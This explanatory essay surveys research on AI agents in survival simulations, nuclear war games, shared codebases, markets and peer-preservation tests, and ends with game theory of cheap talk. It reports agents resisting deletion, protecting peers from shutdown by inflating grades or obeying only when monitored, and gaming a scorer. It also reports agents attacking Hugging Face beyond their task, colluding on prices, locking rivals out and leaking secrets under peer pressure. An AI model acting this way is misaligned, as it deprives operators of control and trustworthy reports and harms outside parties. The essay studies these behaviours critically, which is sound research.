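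This route to cooperation depends on both agents staying in the game, because each cooperates in response to pressure the other can keep applying. In a game like Gathering, an agent can remove its rival instead of adjusting to it, and the longer the removal lasts, the less pressure the rival can apply.

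## How do language-model agents behave in simulations where they can die?

A language model has already learned from human text what hunger, theft and murder are, whereas an agent that learns from scratch has to discover attacking by accident. Researchers can therefore put a language model in a simulated world and study its behavior from the first step. In most of these worlds, an agent needs energy to keep going and is permanently removed if it runs out.

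### A lake that can run dry

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, an early simulation of this kind. No agent dies in it, but a shared resource can run out, and then nobody earns anything more. Five agents, all copies of the same model, share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they privately choose their catches, see what everyone took and then talk. The remaining fish then double, up to the 100-ton limit, but if fewer than 5 tons remain, fishing ends for good. If each agent takes 10 tons a month, they can fish indefinitely, and each lands 120 tons over the game's 12 months, compared with an average of 20 tons if they empty the lake in the first month.

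Two other versions replace the fish with pasture or clean river water but keep the same arithmetic. Each model had 15 runs, five of each version. The resource lasted the full year in eight runs for GPT-4o, seven for Claude 3 Opus, six for GPT-4 Turbo, three for Qwen-110B and one for GPT-4. The other eight models in the main comparison never made the resource last the year, and mostly exhausted it in the first month.

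Removing the monthly discussion raised overuse by about 22% among the four best models. In most conversations, the agents had agreed on a limit at or below the sustainable level. These agreements were not binding, but everyone could see from the next month's catches whether an agent had broken its promise. The agreements were also fragile. A newcomer instructed to maximise its own profit cut GPT-4o's survival rate from 53% to 33%.

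The failures come more from poor foresight than from greed. Models that did better on separate questions about sustainable catches also kept the resource going for longer. Piatti and colleagues then added a sentence to each agent's memory warning that stocks would fall if everyone took more than a stated amount, and the resource lasted four months longer on average. They present this as "what if everybody did that?" moral reasoning. But the warning also gives the exact sustainable limit, so the agents don't have to calculate it, and the experiment can't separate the effect of the moral reasoning from the effect of the number.

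All these models are now old, so their survival rates are only of historical interest. Researchers still use the GovSim environment. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) uses it to study self-government in a commons.

### Two agents and no food

Unlike GovSim, the simulation in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* lets agents hurt each other directly. This is the 2025 study by Atsushi Masumori and Takashi Ikegami in which GPT-4o attacked less often when the prompt mentioned a game. The agents live on a 30-by-30 grid, and the prompt gives them no goal. Moving uses 2 units of energy, staying put uses 1 and reproducing uses 150, while a patch of food provides 50. An agent can give energy to a neighbour, or kill the neighbour and take its energy. An agent dies when its energy falls below zero.

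When food was plentiful and agents could not share or attack, GPT-4o-mini agents reproduced without being told to, and their numbers grew exponentially. In longer simulations with all the options available and room for 60 agents, GPT-4o shared often and attacked occasionally, Gemini 2.5 Flash shared less when it attacked more, and GPT-4.1-mini kept trying to reproduce and rarely shared.

The researchers then created extreme scarcity by placing two agents side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food on the grid. In a separate experiment, they told a single agent to fetch treasure from the north, which required crossing a poison zone. The table shows how often each model attacked or shared in the scarcity trials, how often it attacked when the prompt also called the situation a game, and how often it followed the treasure instruction.

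| Model | Attacked | Shared | Attacked, "game" prompt | Obeyed despite poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 0% | 17% | 33% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 17% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 83% | 0% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% | 83% |

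All of these percentages are multiples of one-sixth, and the published averages and spreads for sharing also fit six trials per model and condition. GPT-4o's 83% would then be five attacks in six trials. The paper's abstract attributes rates above 80% to "the strongest models", but only GPT-4o exceeded that level. Five of the eight models never attacked. Size doesn't explain the difference, because GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 attacked as rarely as the small models.

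An attack could only delay the attacker's death, because an agent that stands still uses up 20 units of energy in 20 steps and killing its neighbour brings at most another 20. But the agents couldn't know that the whole grid had no food, so the delay might have looked worthwhile. One attacker apologised first: "Apologies, but I need energy to survive. Initiating attack." In many other trials, the two agents looked for food together until both died.

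### How much the wording suggested

Nobody told these agents to survive, and Masumori and Ikegami conclude that the models absorbed survival habits from human writing. But the prompt also encouraged such habits. It included the rule that an agent without energy would "die", and it listed "attack and kill" among the possible actions. At each step the agent saw its age, labelled "steps survived", and a list of its descendants, and had to describe its "thoughts and feelings". If models tend to continue familiar stories, as the imitation explanation of the blackmail tests supposes, these details could have led the agents to continue a story about survival.

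In preliminary runs, the researchers replaced one of these phrases, "attack and kill", with "attack and eliminate" or simply "attack", and saw similar behaviour. They report no such check for "die". A cleaner test would keep the same rules but call the energy "credits" and end an agent's session at zero without mentioning death.

GPT-4o attacked in five of six trials without the "game" prompt and in one of six with it. The researchers read this drop as a sign that its aggression had reflected a real survival instinct, but six trials are too few to settle that. By Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small samples, a gap at least this large would arise about 8% of the time if the prompt had no effect. The prompt made no difference to Gemini 2.5 Pro.

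The poison experiment doesn't show a consistent survival instinct either. Gemini 2.5 Pro killed its neighbour for energy in half of the scarcity trials but always walked into the poison when told to. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave energy away in most trials but usually refused the poison. If one wish to live drove both behaviours, the same models should have attacked and refused the poison, but only GPT-4o fits that pattern.

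A refusal is also ambiguous. Every model except GPT-4o-mini obeyed every time in the safe version, so the poison clearly mattered. But the prompt's warning that an agent stepping into the zone would "die soon" leaves open whether it could reach the treasure first. An agent that cared only about the treasure might also refuse if it expected to die on the way. The researchers could separate this motive from self-preservation by stating that the poison acts only after the agent delivers the treasure.

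### A town with hardly any crime and no survivors

Emergence AI, a startup that helps businesses build AI applications, ran much longer simulations. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes five simulated towns with ten agents each. The agents could move between more than 40 places, hold jobs, write diaries and vote on proposals at the town hall. They lost energy over time and had to act to earn more. An agent died if its energy ran out or if the others voted to remove it, which took 70% of the votes. Theft, violence and arson were against the rules, but agents could still commit them.

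Four towns ran on one model each, and the fifth mixed all four models. Unlike the agents on the grid, the agents in these towns seem to have been told explicitly that they needed to survive, according to SAN's *Researchers put chatbots in a simulation*. The towns ran for 15 days or until every agent was dead. Emergence AI's own shorter account, *Emergence World*, gives the number of crimes, counting successful punches, thefts and arson attacks.

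| Town | Crimes | Agents alive at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 |
| Mixed | 352 | 3 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 0, after about 4 days |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0, within 7 days |

Crime rates predicted survival poorly. The Grok and Gemini towns both averaged about 46 crimes a day, but everyone in the Grok town died and nobody in the Gemini town did. The GPT-5-mini town had almost no crime, and all its agents died because they didn't take the actions that earn energy. They also never voted on any of the proposals before them. This looks more like incompetence than indifference to death, since an agent that values its survival highly can still starve if it doesn't work out how to earn energy.

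Crime in the mixed town rose quickly and then levelled off. Akkil and colleagues suggest that the agents may have developed some restraint, but a simpler explanation is that seven of the ten had died by then. Similarly, attacks among the trained agents that harvested apples protected the supply by keeping some harvesters out of the game.

The Claude agents in the mixed town stole and intimidated others, although the all-Claude town had no crime. Emergence AI suggests that they learned this behaviour from their neighbours. They might equally have been retaliating, or replacing what others had stolen from them. The logs could help distinguish these explanations, because retaliation should follow a loss, while imitation could also occur in agents that nobody had harmed.

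Some agents didn't put their own survival first. One, called Mira, cast the deciding vote for its own removal after government and relationships in the town broke down. In its diary, Mira called the vote "the only remaining act of agency that preserves coherence". The survivors in the mixed town wanted company, so they approved a proposal to create a new agent and published a welcome letter. The town hall marked the proposal as implemented, but the agent never appeared.

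These results show what can happen, but not how often. Akkil and colleagues ran each town several times and say the broad outcome was the same each time, but their figures come from one representative run per town. Emergence AI declines to draw causal conclusions about the models. It does draw one commercial-sounding lesson, that future systems need formally verified safety architectures, but its two-week simulation couldn't test this because none of the towns had such an architecture.

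### Leaving others alone and helping them

Counting attacks doesn't show whether an agent helps its neighbour or ignores it. In the scarcity trials on the grid, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Haiku were equally peaceful, but Haiku shared in five of six trials while GPT-4.1 never did. The GovSim agents couldn't attack each other, but most groups still ruined themselves within weeks.

Cooperation in these worlds also requires some competence. The fishing agents had to work out a sustainable catch, and the agents in the towns had to learn how to earn energy before they had any to give. A better measure would therefore record both what an agent gives up for others and whether the group gets what it needs. Akkil and colleagues partly do this by tracking the credits that agents voluntarily transfer to one another. They also count votes, but high participation doesn't show that agents cooperated carefully.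 In the Claude town, 98% of the votes cast on 58 proposals were in favor, which they compare to a rubber stamp.

### Adding shocks

A second simulation in September 2026 put the agents under more pressure. Barkley (2026), in *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment*, reports that Emergence AI ran seven identical worlds on different models for 16 days and introduced events such as phishing attacks and misinformation campaigns. In one case, agents accepted false information from others without checking it and voted to "kill" another agent. Some agents tried to hide their actions. When agents believed people might end the experiment, they looked for ways to survive deletion.

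On the grid, one neighbour can kill an agent, but where agents die by vote, an agent's survival depends on what most of the others believe, and a false rumour can be fatal. An agent that wants to survive then has a reason to keep a good reputation, but also to spread rumours about a rival first. The reported episodes show that such votes can go wrong, but without rates or a comparison with undisturbed worlds, it is unclear how much the shocks contributed.

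### Nuclear crises between models

In the most violent of these simulations, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played in pairs as the leaders of rival nuclear powers and risked their countries' survival. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) matched each pair of models six times and each model against itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

On every turn, both models assessed the situation and predicted the opponent's next move. Each then announced an intention and separately chose an action, without knowing what the other was choosing. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne scored each option on a scale that reached 1,000, but the models saw only descriptions. Occasionally the software simulated an accident by replacing a chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only the side whose action was replaced knew it was accidental.

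Each model played 14 sides in total, counting both sides when it played itself. The table shows how often each reached a given level.

| Level reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling, such as alerts | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Use of tactical nuclear weapons | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat of strategic nuclear strikes | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

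Gemini's 7% represents one game, in which it deliberately chose all-out war. GPT-5.2's 14% represents two games, and in both an accident turned a lesser nuclear action into all-out war. No model chose any of the eight concession options, even when it was losing. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear threats and attacks.

GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when games had a deadline. Without one, it used tactical nuclear weapons when playing one of its six sides, and it lost all four games against other models. With a deadline, it used them every time and won six out of eight games. This is consistent with players knowing which round is last, since a side that will lose at the deadline has no future to protect. Payne cautions that only some scenarios had deadlines, so their stories may also have contributed to the difference.

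Claude and GPT-5.2 did what they had announced in 72% to 75% of turns, and Gemini did so in half. Claude's moves matched its announcements 84% of the time for low-level actions, but 70% of its mid-level actions and 60% of its high-level ones were more aggressive than announced. Opponents could see this record but did not adjust.

Some gaps between words and actions were accidental. In one game, GPT-5.2 announced and chose a large nuclear campaign, but an accident turned it into all-out war. The opponent had expected restraint because GPT-5.2 had backed away from its threats for most of the game. Payne describes this as exploiting a reputation, but allows that it may not have been intentional.

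Payne also argues that conflict came sooner when both sides were credible, but the games between copies of the same model are weak evidence for this. The two copies of Claude found each other highly credible, and their game ended in seven turns. The two copies of GPT-5.2 were just as credible to each other but played for 40 turns. The copies of Gemini, which had little credibility, reached the nuclear level earliest, on turn 1.

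### Do the models lack dread?

Language models may use nuclear weapons so often because they don't dread nuclear war as people do. Payne argued in earlier work that AI systems lack the bodily emotions that shape human judgement in war, for better and for worse. Payne also cites a 2024 experiment by Max Lamparth and colleagues, in which language models acted significantly more aggressively than national security experts did in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

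All three models presumably lack dread, however, so its absence can't explain the differences between them. It also can't explain why GPT-5.2 avoided nuclear weapons in nearly all its games without a deadline but used them in every game with one. Claude threatened strategic strikes more than any other model but never went to all-out war. It held back for some reason other than a human fear of dying, so that fear isn't the only thing that can limit escalation.

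The design offers other reasons for aggression. The briefing gave one of the two leaders a risk-tolerant personality, and the models were told that leader was "unpredictable", so some of the recklessness may have come from playing the assigned role. The games also rewarded winning, and nobody died in them. A person playing the same game would also have little to fear, so it is unfair to compare the models with real leaders, as Payne does in calling the rates remarkably high against the historical record.

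Dread might not make a model more careful. In the earlier first-strike example, fear of elimination discouraged an unprovoked attack but strengthened the reason to strike first when an attack seemed likely. Amplifying Claude Sonnet 4.5's representation of desperation also made blackmail more common. A fair test would have people and models play the same crisis with the same briefings, deadlines and prizes, but vary what the loser forfeits. If people became more cautious as they stood to lose more and the models didn't, the missing dread would be a much better explanation.

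## What have AI agents done to and for one another in shared computer systems?

Agents that do ordinary work on computers may encounter one another when they share a codebase, a queue for processing time or a market. In 2026, researchers reported agents sabotaging rivals on such systems, but also protecting other models from deletion and giving up their own chances of success to help a group.

### Three copies of one model and one codebase

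An experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) used a setup like the shared server, but the agents' tasks were incompatible. Three copies of the same Claude model each had to rewrite the same program in a different programming language. The program ran on a machine all three could reach, and nobody told them about each other. A similar incident in real use gave the researchers the idea. They ran 120 episodes per model and watched each episode for up to four hours.

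Copies of every model soon mistook the others' changes for deliberate obstruction. They shut down rivals' programs, locked rivals out of the machine and disguised their own code as someone else's. Their suspicion is understandable, since each agent saw its work disappear without explanation, but the others were following their own instructions.

Anthropic counted an episode as ending by force if one of the three agents locked the others out, by passivity if all but one gave up, and by truce if all three agreed on a way to stop. With the newest large model, Mythos 5, 98% of episodes ended in a truce. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most episodes ended by force or were still unsettled when time ran out.

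In some episodes that ended in a truce, a copy of Mythos 5 or its predecessor, Mythos Preview, first won by force and then reversed what it had done. The agents that made peace had usually realised that the others had conflicting instructions, not ill will. Many apologised in writing, removed their harmful code and asked for a person to step in. Anthropic concludes that being more capable doesn't make a model more cooperative, because a capable agent can also lock its rivals out faster.

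In several episodes, copies of Mythos 5 settled their dispute over which programming language to use with a contest to see which made the program run best. Suppose each of three agents values a win for its own language at 1 and any other outcome at 0. If they are evenly matched, each has a one-in-three chance of winning whether they fight or hold a fair contest, but fighting also wastes hours and may break the program. All three therefore do better to agree to a contest beforehand. Once it is over, though, the losers would do better to resume fighting, because a small chance of winning is better than none. In the episode Anthropic describes, the losers conceded anyway, keeping an agreement that no longer served the task they had been given, although the stakes were low.

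That is good for peace among agents but less good for the people who gave them their tasks. At most one of the three instructions could succeed, and the agents chose which two to drop when they could have left the choice to a person. The contest was also not quite neutral, because the agent working in the language Rust looked for measures that would seem fair to the others and still favour Rust. The 98% figure measures how often the agents agreed to stop fighting, not how often they asked anyone whose instructions they should drop.

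The agents in this experiment had an incentive to dominate, because locking a rival out for good would let their own version of the program stand. This was enough to start a conflict, even though nothing threatened the agents' existence. A wish to survive might have made the fighting worse.

### Price-fixing and an overloaded queue

The same study placed three to eight agents in a market as rival sellers. All paid the same wholesale price, and each aimed to maximise its own profit. Economists call this a Bertrand game. Buyers go to the cheapest seller, so each seller has a reason to undercut the others until the price is close to cost.

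When the agents had a private channel, they avoided this almost immediately, and by the third round they had agreed on minimum prices. When the researchers removed every direct channel, the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny by reading a public list of offers.

In theory, such an agreement should be harder to keep with more sellers. Suppose the agreed price brings in a total profit of 120 a round. Three sellers get 40 each. A seller that undercuts the others slightly takes nearly all of the 120 once, and then gets nothing if they respond with a lasting price war. With a discount factor of δ, keeping to the price is worthwhile when

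40/(1 − δ) ≥ 120

or when δ is at least two-thirds. Eight sellers get only 15 each, and the threshold rises to seven-eighths. Copies of one model may find it easier to collude than these numbers suggest, since each can expect the others to reason as it does.

Thinking alike doesn't always help agents cooperate. When Anthropic had its agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma with communication, they all settled on the same strategy and then defected at the same time, which lowered everyone's score. The programs that cooperate with exact copies of themselves do so because they check for a copy first. Agents that just happen to make the same choice can all defect as easily as they can all cooperate.

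In another test, agents had to submit jobs to a system with limited capacity and could not coordinate. Each could improve its chances by asking more often, so they set up automatic requests that repeated 30 times a second. In one run they sent 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs. This is a social dilemma like the overfished lake, but it unfolded so fast that people had little time to intervene. Anthropic presents these cases as examples of what can go wrong, so they provide little evidence of how often it does.

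### Protecting a model from shutdown

Agents can also side with another model against the person giving the instructions. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, a paper by Yujin Potter and colleagues at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, tested this with eight models: Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, DeepSeek V3.1, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 4.7. Each model had a routine task in which following instructions would lead to the shutdown or loss of another AI model, its "peer".

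There were six scenarios, which *Peer preservation in LLMs* (2026), an independent replication, describes in detail.

| The model's task | What would protect the peer |
|---|---|
| Grade a year of poor financial results, where the lowest grade means shutdown | Giving a better grade |
| Score 20 of the peer's answers, most of them bad, against a pass mark | Giving a passing score |
| The same, with access to the shutdown setting | Switching the setting off |
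| The same, with orders to carry out the shutdown, sometimes under monitoring | Following orders only when monitored |
| Move recent files off a server that will close, leaving older ones behind | Moving the peer's older file too |
| Delete files from a server to free space | Saving the peer's file elsewhere |

The model also received information about how well it had worked with the peer before, including a trust score of 9.5 out of 10 for a good peer, 5.2 for a neutral one and 2.1 for a bad one. This information could appear in a company file, the model's instructions or a summary of its own memory. The researchers measured score inflation only as the difference from a baseline, so that they would not mistake ordinary lenient marking for protection.

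All eight models protected the peer in some way. They did so more often when they had worked well with it, and the highest rate was 99%. But they also protected peers that they recognised as uncooperative. The models resisted their own shutdown more when a peer was present, which suggests that peers can strengthen self-preserving behaviour.

Some models, notably Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, sometimes openly refused the task instead because they considered shutting the peer down unethical. The researchers recorded refusals separately, since these can also interfere with human control. Refusals are much less worrying than the covert acts because the operator knows about them and can shut the peer down some other way. An operator who receives an inflated score doesn't know there is a decision to make.

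### Loyalty, leniency or a leading set-up

Dawn Song, the Berkeley computer scientist who led the research, said in Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) that "the peer preservation was not mentioned in the prompt at all." The models were therefore not following an order to protect the peer. But the documents still suggested a story in which a trusted colleague would be lost unless the model acted. Critics cited in *Why AI Peer-Preservation Is the Alignment Problem Companies Are Not Ready For* argue that the results may therefore reflect the structure of the experiment more than cooperation between AIs, and that the models may have recognised a simulation.

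Potter replied that the team never claimed the models had a genuine motive to preserve their peers. That fairly answers people who read solidarity into the results, because the models did save files, whatever the cause. But it doesn't address the point about simulations. If models behave this way mainly when a scene looks staged, the rates are weak evidence of how often they would do it in real work.

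The replication is some evidence that the effect is real but less specific than its name. It covered five of the eight models, with 50 runs for each combination of model, scenario and history. A better history led to more protection in most scenarios. Protection rates were within 10 percentage points of the original for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5, but differed by more than 20 points for Gemini 3 Flash. When Potter's team reran Gemini 3 Flash, its results differed from those it had published, possibly because Google had changed the model since.

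The replication also replaced the AI peer with a human employee who would be fired after a low score. The four models in this test protected the employee about as much as they had protected the AI. So they may simply be reluctant to harm a colleague who has done well, or a good reputation may have led them to judge the same poor work more kindly. Kinder judgment could explain generous grades, but not moving a file against instructions.

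Confusion about the instructions explains the results of some shutdown tests, but it doesn't seem to explain why Kimi K2.5 protected its peers. In 99% of the runs where it misbehaved, it wrote in its reasoning that its action conflicted with its instructions and gave a reason for going ahead, according to another model that classified the transcripts. In the Qwen3.5 family, smaller models generally protected peers more than larger ones did, perhaps partly through carelessness.

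Training changed how one small model, OLMo-3-7B, protected its peer, but hardly changed its total rate of misconduct across all four kinds. From an early stage of training to the final one, its rate of saving the peer's file fell from 9.1% to 2.8%, while its rate of complying only when monitored rose from 0.7% to 5%. A developer who checked only for saved files would have concluded that the problem was nearly gone.

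Some models do seem to favour models from their own family. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) studied how five models treated other models in seven settings, such as working with a helper agent that expressed distress. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed more consideration for models of their own family than for others. This is compatible with the replication, which compared AIs with people rather than with other families of AIs. Opus 4.8, the most considerate of the five, also helped more when helping disrupted less of its other work. Cassel and colleagues call this regard "apparent" because behaviour that looks considerate can have other causes.

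### The message board in the Hugging Face incident

The largest known case of agents helping one another arose during a test of hacking skill called ExploitGym. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on the test in July 2026 and meant each to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another, and around 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

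Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's offices to study the agents' messages and reasoning. According to their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), about 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week.

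Many of these agents had a task that nobody could solve in the intended way. ExploitGym estimates that 30% to 40% of its tasks are like this by accident. A general trick for fooling the automatic scorer would help every agent in this position, and one agent could use it without depriving the others. In Anthropic's experiment, by contrast, the program could end up in only one language. This difference in incentives may explain much of the difference in how the agents treated each other, although the models also came from different companies.

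Within days, the agents were asking each other for help, dividing up the research, and announcing plans so that others could object. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, some agents began to sign messages cryptographically so that others could check who had sent them. At least 19 agents posted the keys for this, and they had sent 429 signed messages by 13 July. But one agent accepted a signature without checking it, and another gave the rest about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan, then treated their silence as consent.

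One agent took on much of the coordination. It had the same task as the agent that had started the board but far more time left, so the older agent handed over its notes. An agent with a strong wish to stay in charge might have kept them. The handover is closer to what Bostrom expected of software agents that care more about a goal than about which copy pursues it.

The agents cooperated with each other far better than with people. They often wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, but over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board at the time joined in. One declined because it considered the activity malicious. Another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset, and the agent that had proposed it dropped the idea. A search of the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a person, but none did.

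### Giving up a score for the group

Some of the research required an agent to risk its own result. For example, an agent could arrange for the group to receive information about the scorer after it submitted its answer. The agent could not use the information itself because its run ended when it submitted, and a malfunction could make it fail its task. Trying to replace the program that an agent was supposed to attack was riskier, because the agent was almost certain to fail its task if the attempt went wrong. Several agents crashed or ended their own runs in these "self-risking experiments", as Wijk and colleagues call them, while the others gained information.

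The coordinating agent appointed recruiters to find volunteers, mostly among agents with little time left. Some recruiters applied considerable pressure. When one agent tried to put off for two hours an experiment it had promised to run, a recruiter told it that the results would save hundreds of others and asked it to keep its word. The agent appears to have gone ahead. Another agent still had a great deal of time left and hesitated to waste it. After others urged it on, it concluded: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

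That conclusion rested on how the agents expected to be scored. Many had worked out the answer to their task by a forbidden method and thought the scorer would see this in their records and disqualify them, so they believed they had little to lose.

Let s be the amount by which an experiment lowers an agent's own chance of passing. Let n be the number of other agents it helps, d the amount by which it raises each one's chance, and w the weight the agent gives to another's success compared with its own. The sacrifice is worthwhile when

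w × n × d > s

Suppose an experiment would raise 300 agents' chances of passing by 0.1 percentage points each, so that n × d is 0.3. Giving up a 20% chance of passing is then worthwhile to an agent only if it values another agent's success at more than two-thirds of its own. If the agent believes it has only a 1% chance, the threshold falls to one-thirtieth. A very slight concern for others could therefore have produced many of these sacrifices.

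However, OpenAI did not run the check the agents feared, so they could have passed by submitting the answers they already had. They gave up much more than they thought, but we have to judge their motives by what they believed at the time.

These cases are also a poor test of whether the agents wanted to survive. Agents with a strong wish to continue would presumably have been harder to recruit, but the recruiters looked for agents whose runs would end soon anyway and who had little future to protect. In a repeated game, such agents should stop contributing once nobody can repay or punish them later, yet many of them still contributed.

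The investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material in about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. That model made mistakes, and it was one of the two models under investigation. The investigators warn that its summaries may make the agents' reasoning look more charitable, and their coordination more impressive, than it was. They also note that they couldn't question the research model.

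OpenAI also had the right to remove non-public information from the report. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators affected some judgement calls in drafting, but they stand by their conclusions.

### Team reward, obedience and reciprocity

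The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. OpenAI may have trained its agents in groups and rewarded them for the group's result, as it did with the heroes in Dota 2. If an agent's reward is the sum of everyone's scores, then w is 1 during training, and the behaviour could carry over to a test in which each agent has its own score.

OpenAI confirms in its account of the incident that it trains agents to work together. It also says that some agents had collaborated in unapproved ways during training, which it attributes to training them in teams. The account leaves open how the company divided the reward, which matters a lot for this explanation.

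If team reward causes the sacrifice, it should depend on how the agent weighs the group's gain against its own loss. Agents should also do it without being asked, and models that never trained in teams should do it much less. Some of the evidence fits these predictions. The first agents to try the experiments on the scorer were responding to an idea on the board, not an order, and called their actions altruistic. The agent that came up with the idea later prepared its own experiment but cancelled it because it judged the risk to its task too high for what the group would learn. Cotra also said in an interview that some agents kept helping after they had solved their own tasks legitimately.

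When Anthropic asked groups of Claude agents to build a computer game together, two of the newer models, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, avoided conflicts mainly by staying out of each other's files. Only Sonnet 5 both shared files extensively and got most of its changes accepted. Close cooperation evidently doesn't appear in every capable model. But building a game is so different from fooling a scorer that these results are only weak evidence of how training on team reward affects agents.

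Alternatively, the agents may have obeyed instructions they found in their surroundings. A developer could cause this by training helper agents to carry out a coordinating agent's orders, without rewarding equals for each other's success. In i24NEWS's *AI agents are learning to work together* (2026), Tel Aviv University sociologist Or Rubin suggests that a related cause is developers training models to be agreeable, which makes them easy to persuade. If either explanation is right, whether an agent makes a sacrifice should depend on who asks and how insistently. The agent should also comply when the request would help nobody, and stop if its operator tells it to ignore other agents.

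The recruiters' success fits this well, and some volunteers wrote that they ought to obey the group. But agents also refused requests, and most of those that joined the attack had other reasons. An AI classifier reviewed 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour and found that 97 wanted information about the scorer, 25 had an assignment from another agent, and 21 wanted to help their peers or return a favour. An agent could have several reasons, and the investigators did not have time to check the classifications closely. These figures are for the attack, and agents' reasons for experiments that put themselves at risk may have been different.

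A later test by the company AE Studio supports the idea that pressure from other agents matters. TechRadar's *Replacement threat drives AI agents to execute unauthorized scripts* reports that nine coding agents had to repair a program while keeping a password-like token secret. A group of 24 other agents offered them the solution in exchange for the token and for running a script of unknown origin. Over 181 trials, agents gave up the token in 15% of cases and ran the script in 24%. With an ordinary forum, the rates were 2% and 0%. Some models resisted completely, including GPT-6.1 Sol, which refused every such request in 50 trials. Agents that complied got something in return, so their compliance was partly a trade.

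AE Studio also told some agents that this was their last attempt and that another agent would replace them if they failed. Of these, 34% ran the script, compared with 19% of the others. A threat to an agent's future can therefore make it more willing to cooperate with strangers, to its operator's detriment. However, the increase may have come from urgency about the task rather than any wish to continue, because the warning also said this was the agent's last attempt.

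Reciprocity is the remaining explanation. Rubin suggests that models may have learned habits of cooperation and self-sacrifice from human writing, possibly including returning favours and keeping promises. If so, an agent's sacrifices should depend on what others have done for it and what it has promised them, and they should occur in models from many developers, whether or not the models trained in teams. The peer-preservation results are the best evidence for this, because a good shared history increased protection in models from several companies. Reciprocity explains the message board less well, because many newcomers began to help within minutes, before anyone had done much for them.

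A promise, pressure and benefit to the group can all influence one decision. The agent that tried to delay its experiment wrote that the results had high value to many others, that an earlier error had lowered its own value and that it should go ahead out of fairness. A recruiter had also pressured it by reminding it of its promise. Separating these influences would require running the same model again with the promise, the pressure or the benefit to the group removed, but outside researchers have no access to that model.

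## How does deception arise among agents that could gain by cooperating?

The agents on the message board had good reason to believe one another, because a way to fool the scorer would have helped them all. But most agents share only some of their partners' goals. They can gain by exchanging what they know, but each can sometimes gain more by misleading a partner.

### How much a free message can convey

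Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analysed cheap talk between a sender that knows something and a receiver that must act without knowing it. They showed that the sender in effect divides the possible facts into ranges and reveals only which range contains the truth.

Suppose the second server agent has a job that will take between 0 and 10 hours. Every length is equally likely, and only the second agent knows the actual length. The first agent decides how many hours to leave free. It wants to leave exactly as many as the job needs, while the second agent wants an extra hour as a safety margin. Each agent's loss is the square of the difference between the hours left free and the number it wants.

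If the first agent believed exact figures, the second would add an hour to each. The first would then learn to subtract an hour, the second would add two, and the figures would soon mean very little. A vaguer message stays more informative. The second agent says "short" if the job takes under 3 hours and "long" otherwise. The first leaves 1.5 hours for a short job and 6.5 for a long one, the average length in each case. For a 3-hour job, the second agent wants 4 hours, which is equally far from 1.5 and 6.5. It does better to say "short" for a shorter job and "long" for a longer one, so it never gains by misreporting.

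The closer the two agents' wishes are, the more a message can convey. If the second agent wanted only six minutes extra, it could use as many as seven categories. If it wanted two and a half hours extra, the first agent could learn nothing from its messages. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, agents with identical interests can tell each other everything, but if one agent's gain is always the other's loss, talking achieves no more than babbling.

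The example contains no deception, because "short" is vague but true. A receiver that fully understands the sender's incentives is hard to fool. Lies work when the receiver misjudges the sender, or when most senders in a population are honest and few receivers check, as with the cheats in Frank's theory. Partly shared interests make both situations likely, because they give the receiver a reason to listen and the sender an occasional reason to lie.

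An agent can also mislead by keeping quiet. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* places cheap talk, in which lying carries no penalty, at one end of a range, and models in which an agent can withhold information but can't falsify it at the other. Software agents could be at either end. An agent that has to show its partner a tamper-proof log would be at the second, since it can leave out entries but can't invent them.

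### When honesty pays

Suppose the two agents also search a network for idle machines, and an agent that finds one can either tell its partner or hide the find. Hiding it gains the finder 0.4 now. Honest exchange is worth 0.2 to each agent in every later round, compared with searching alone, and it ends for good if either agent catches the other hiding something. With a discount factor of δ, honesty is at least as good when

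0.2 × δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 0.4

or when δ is at least two-thirds.

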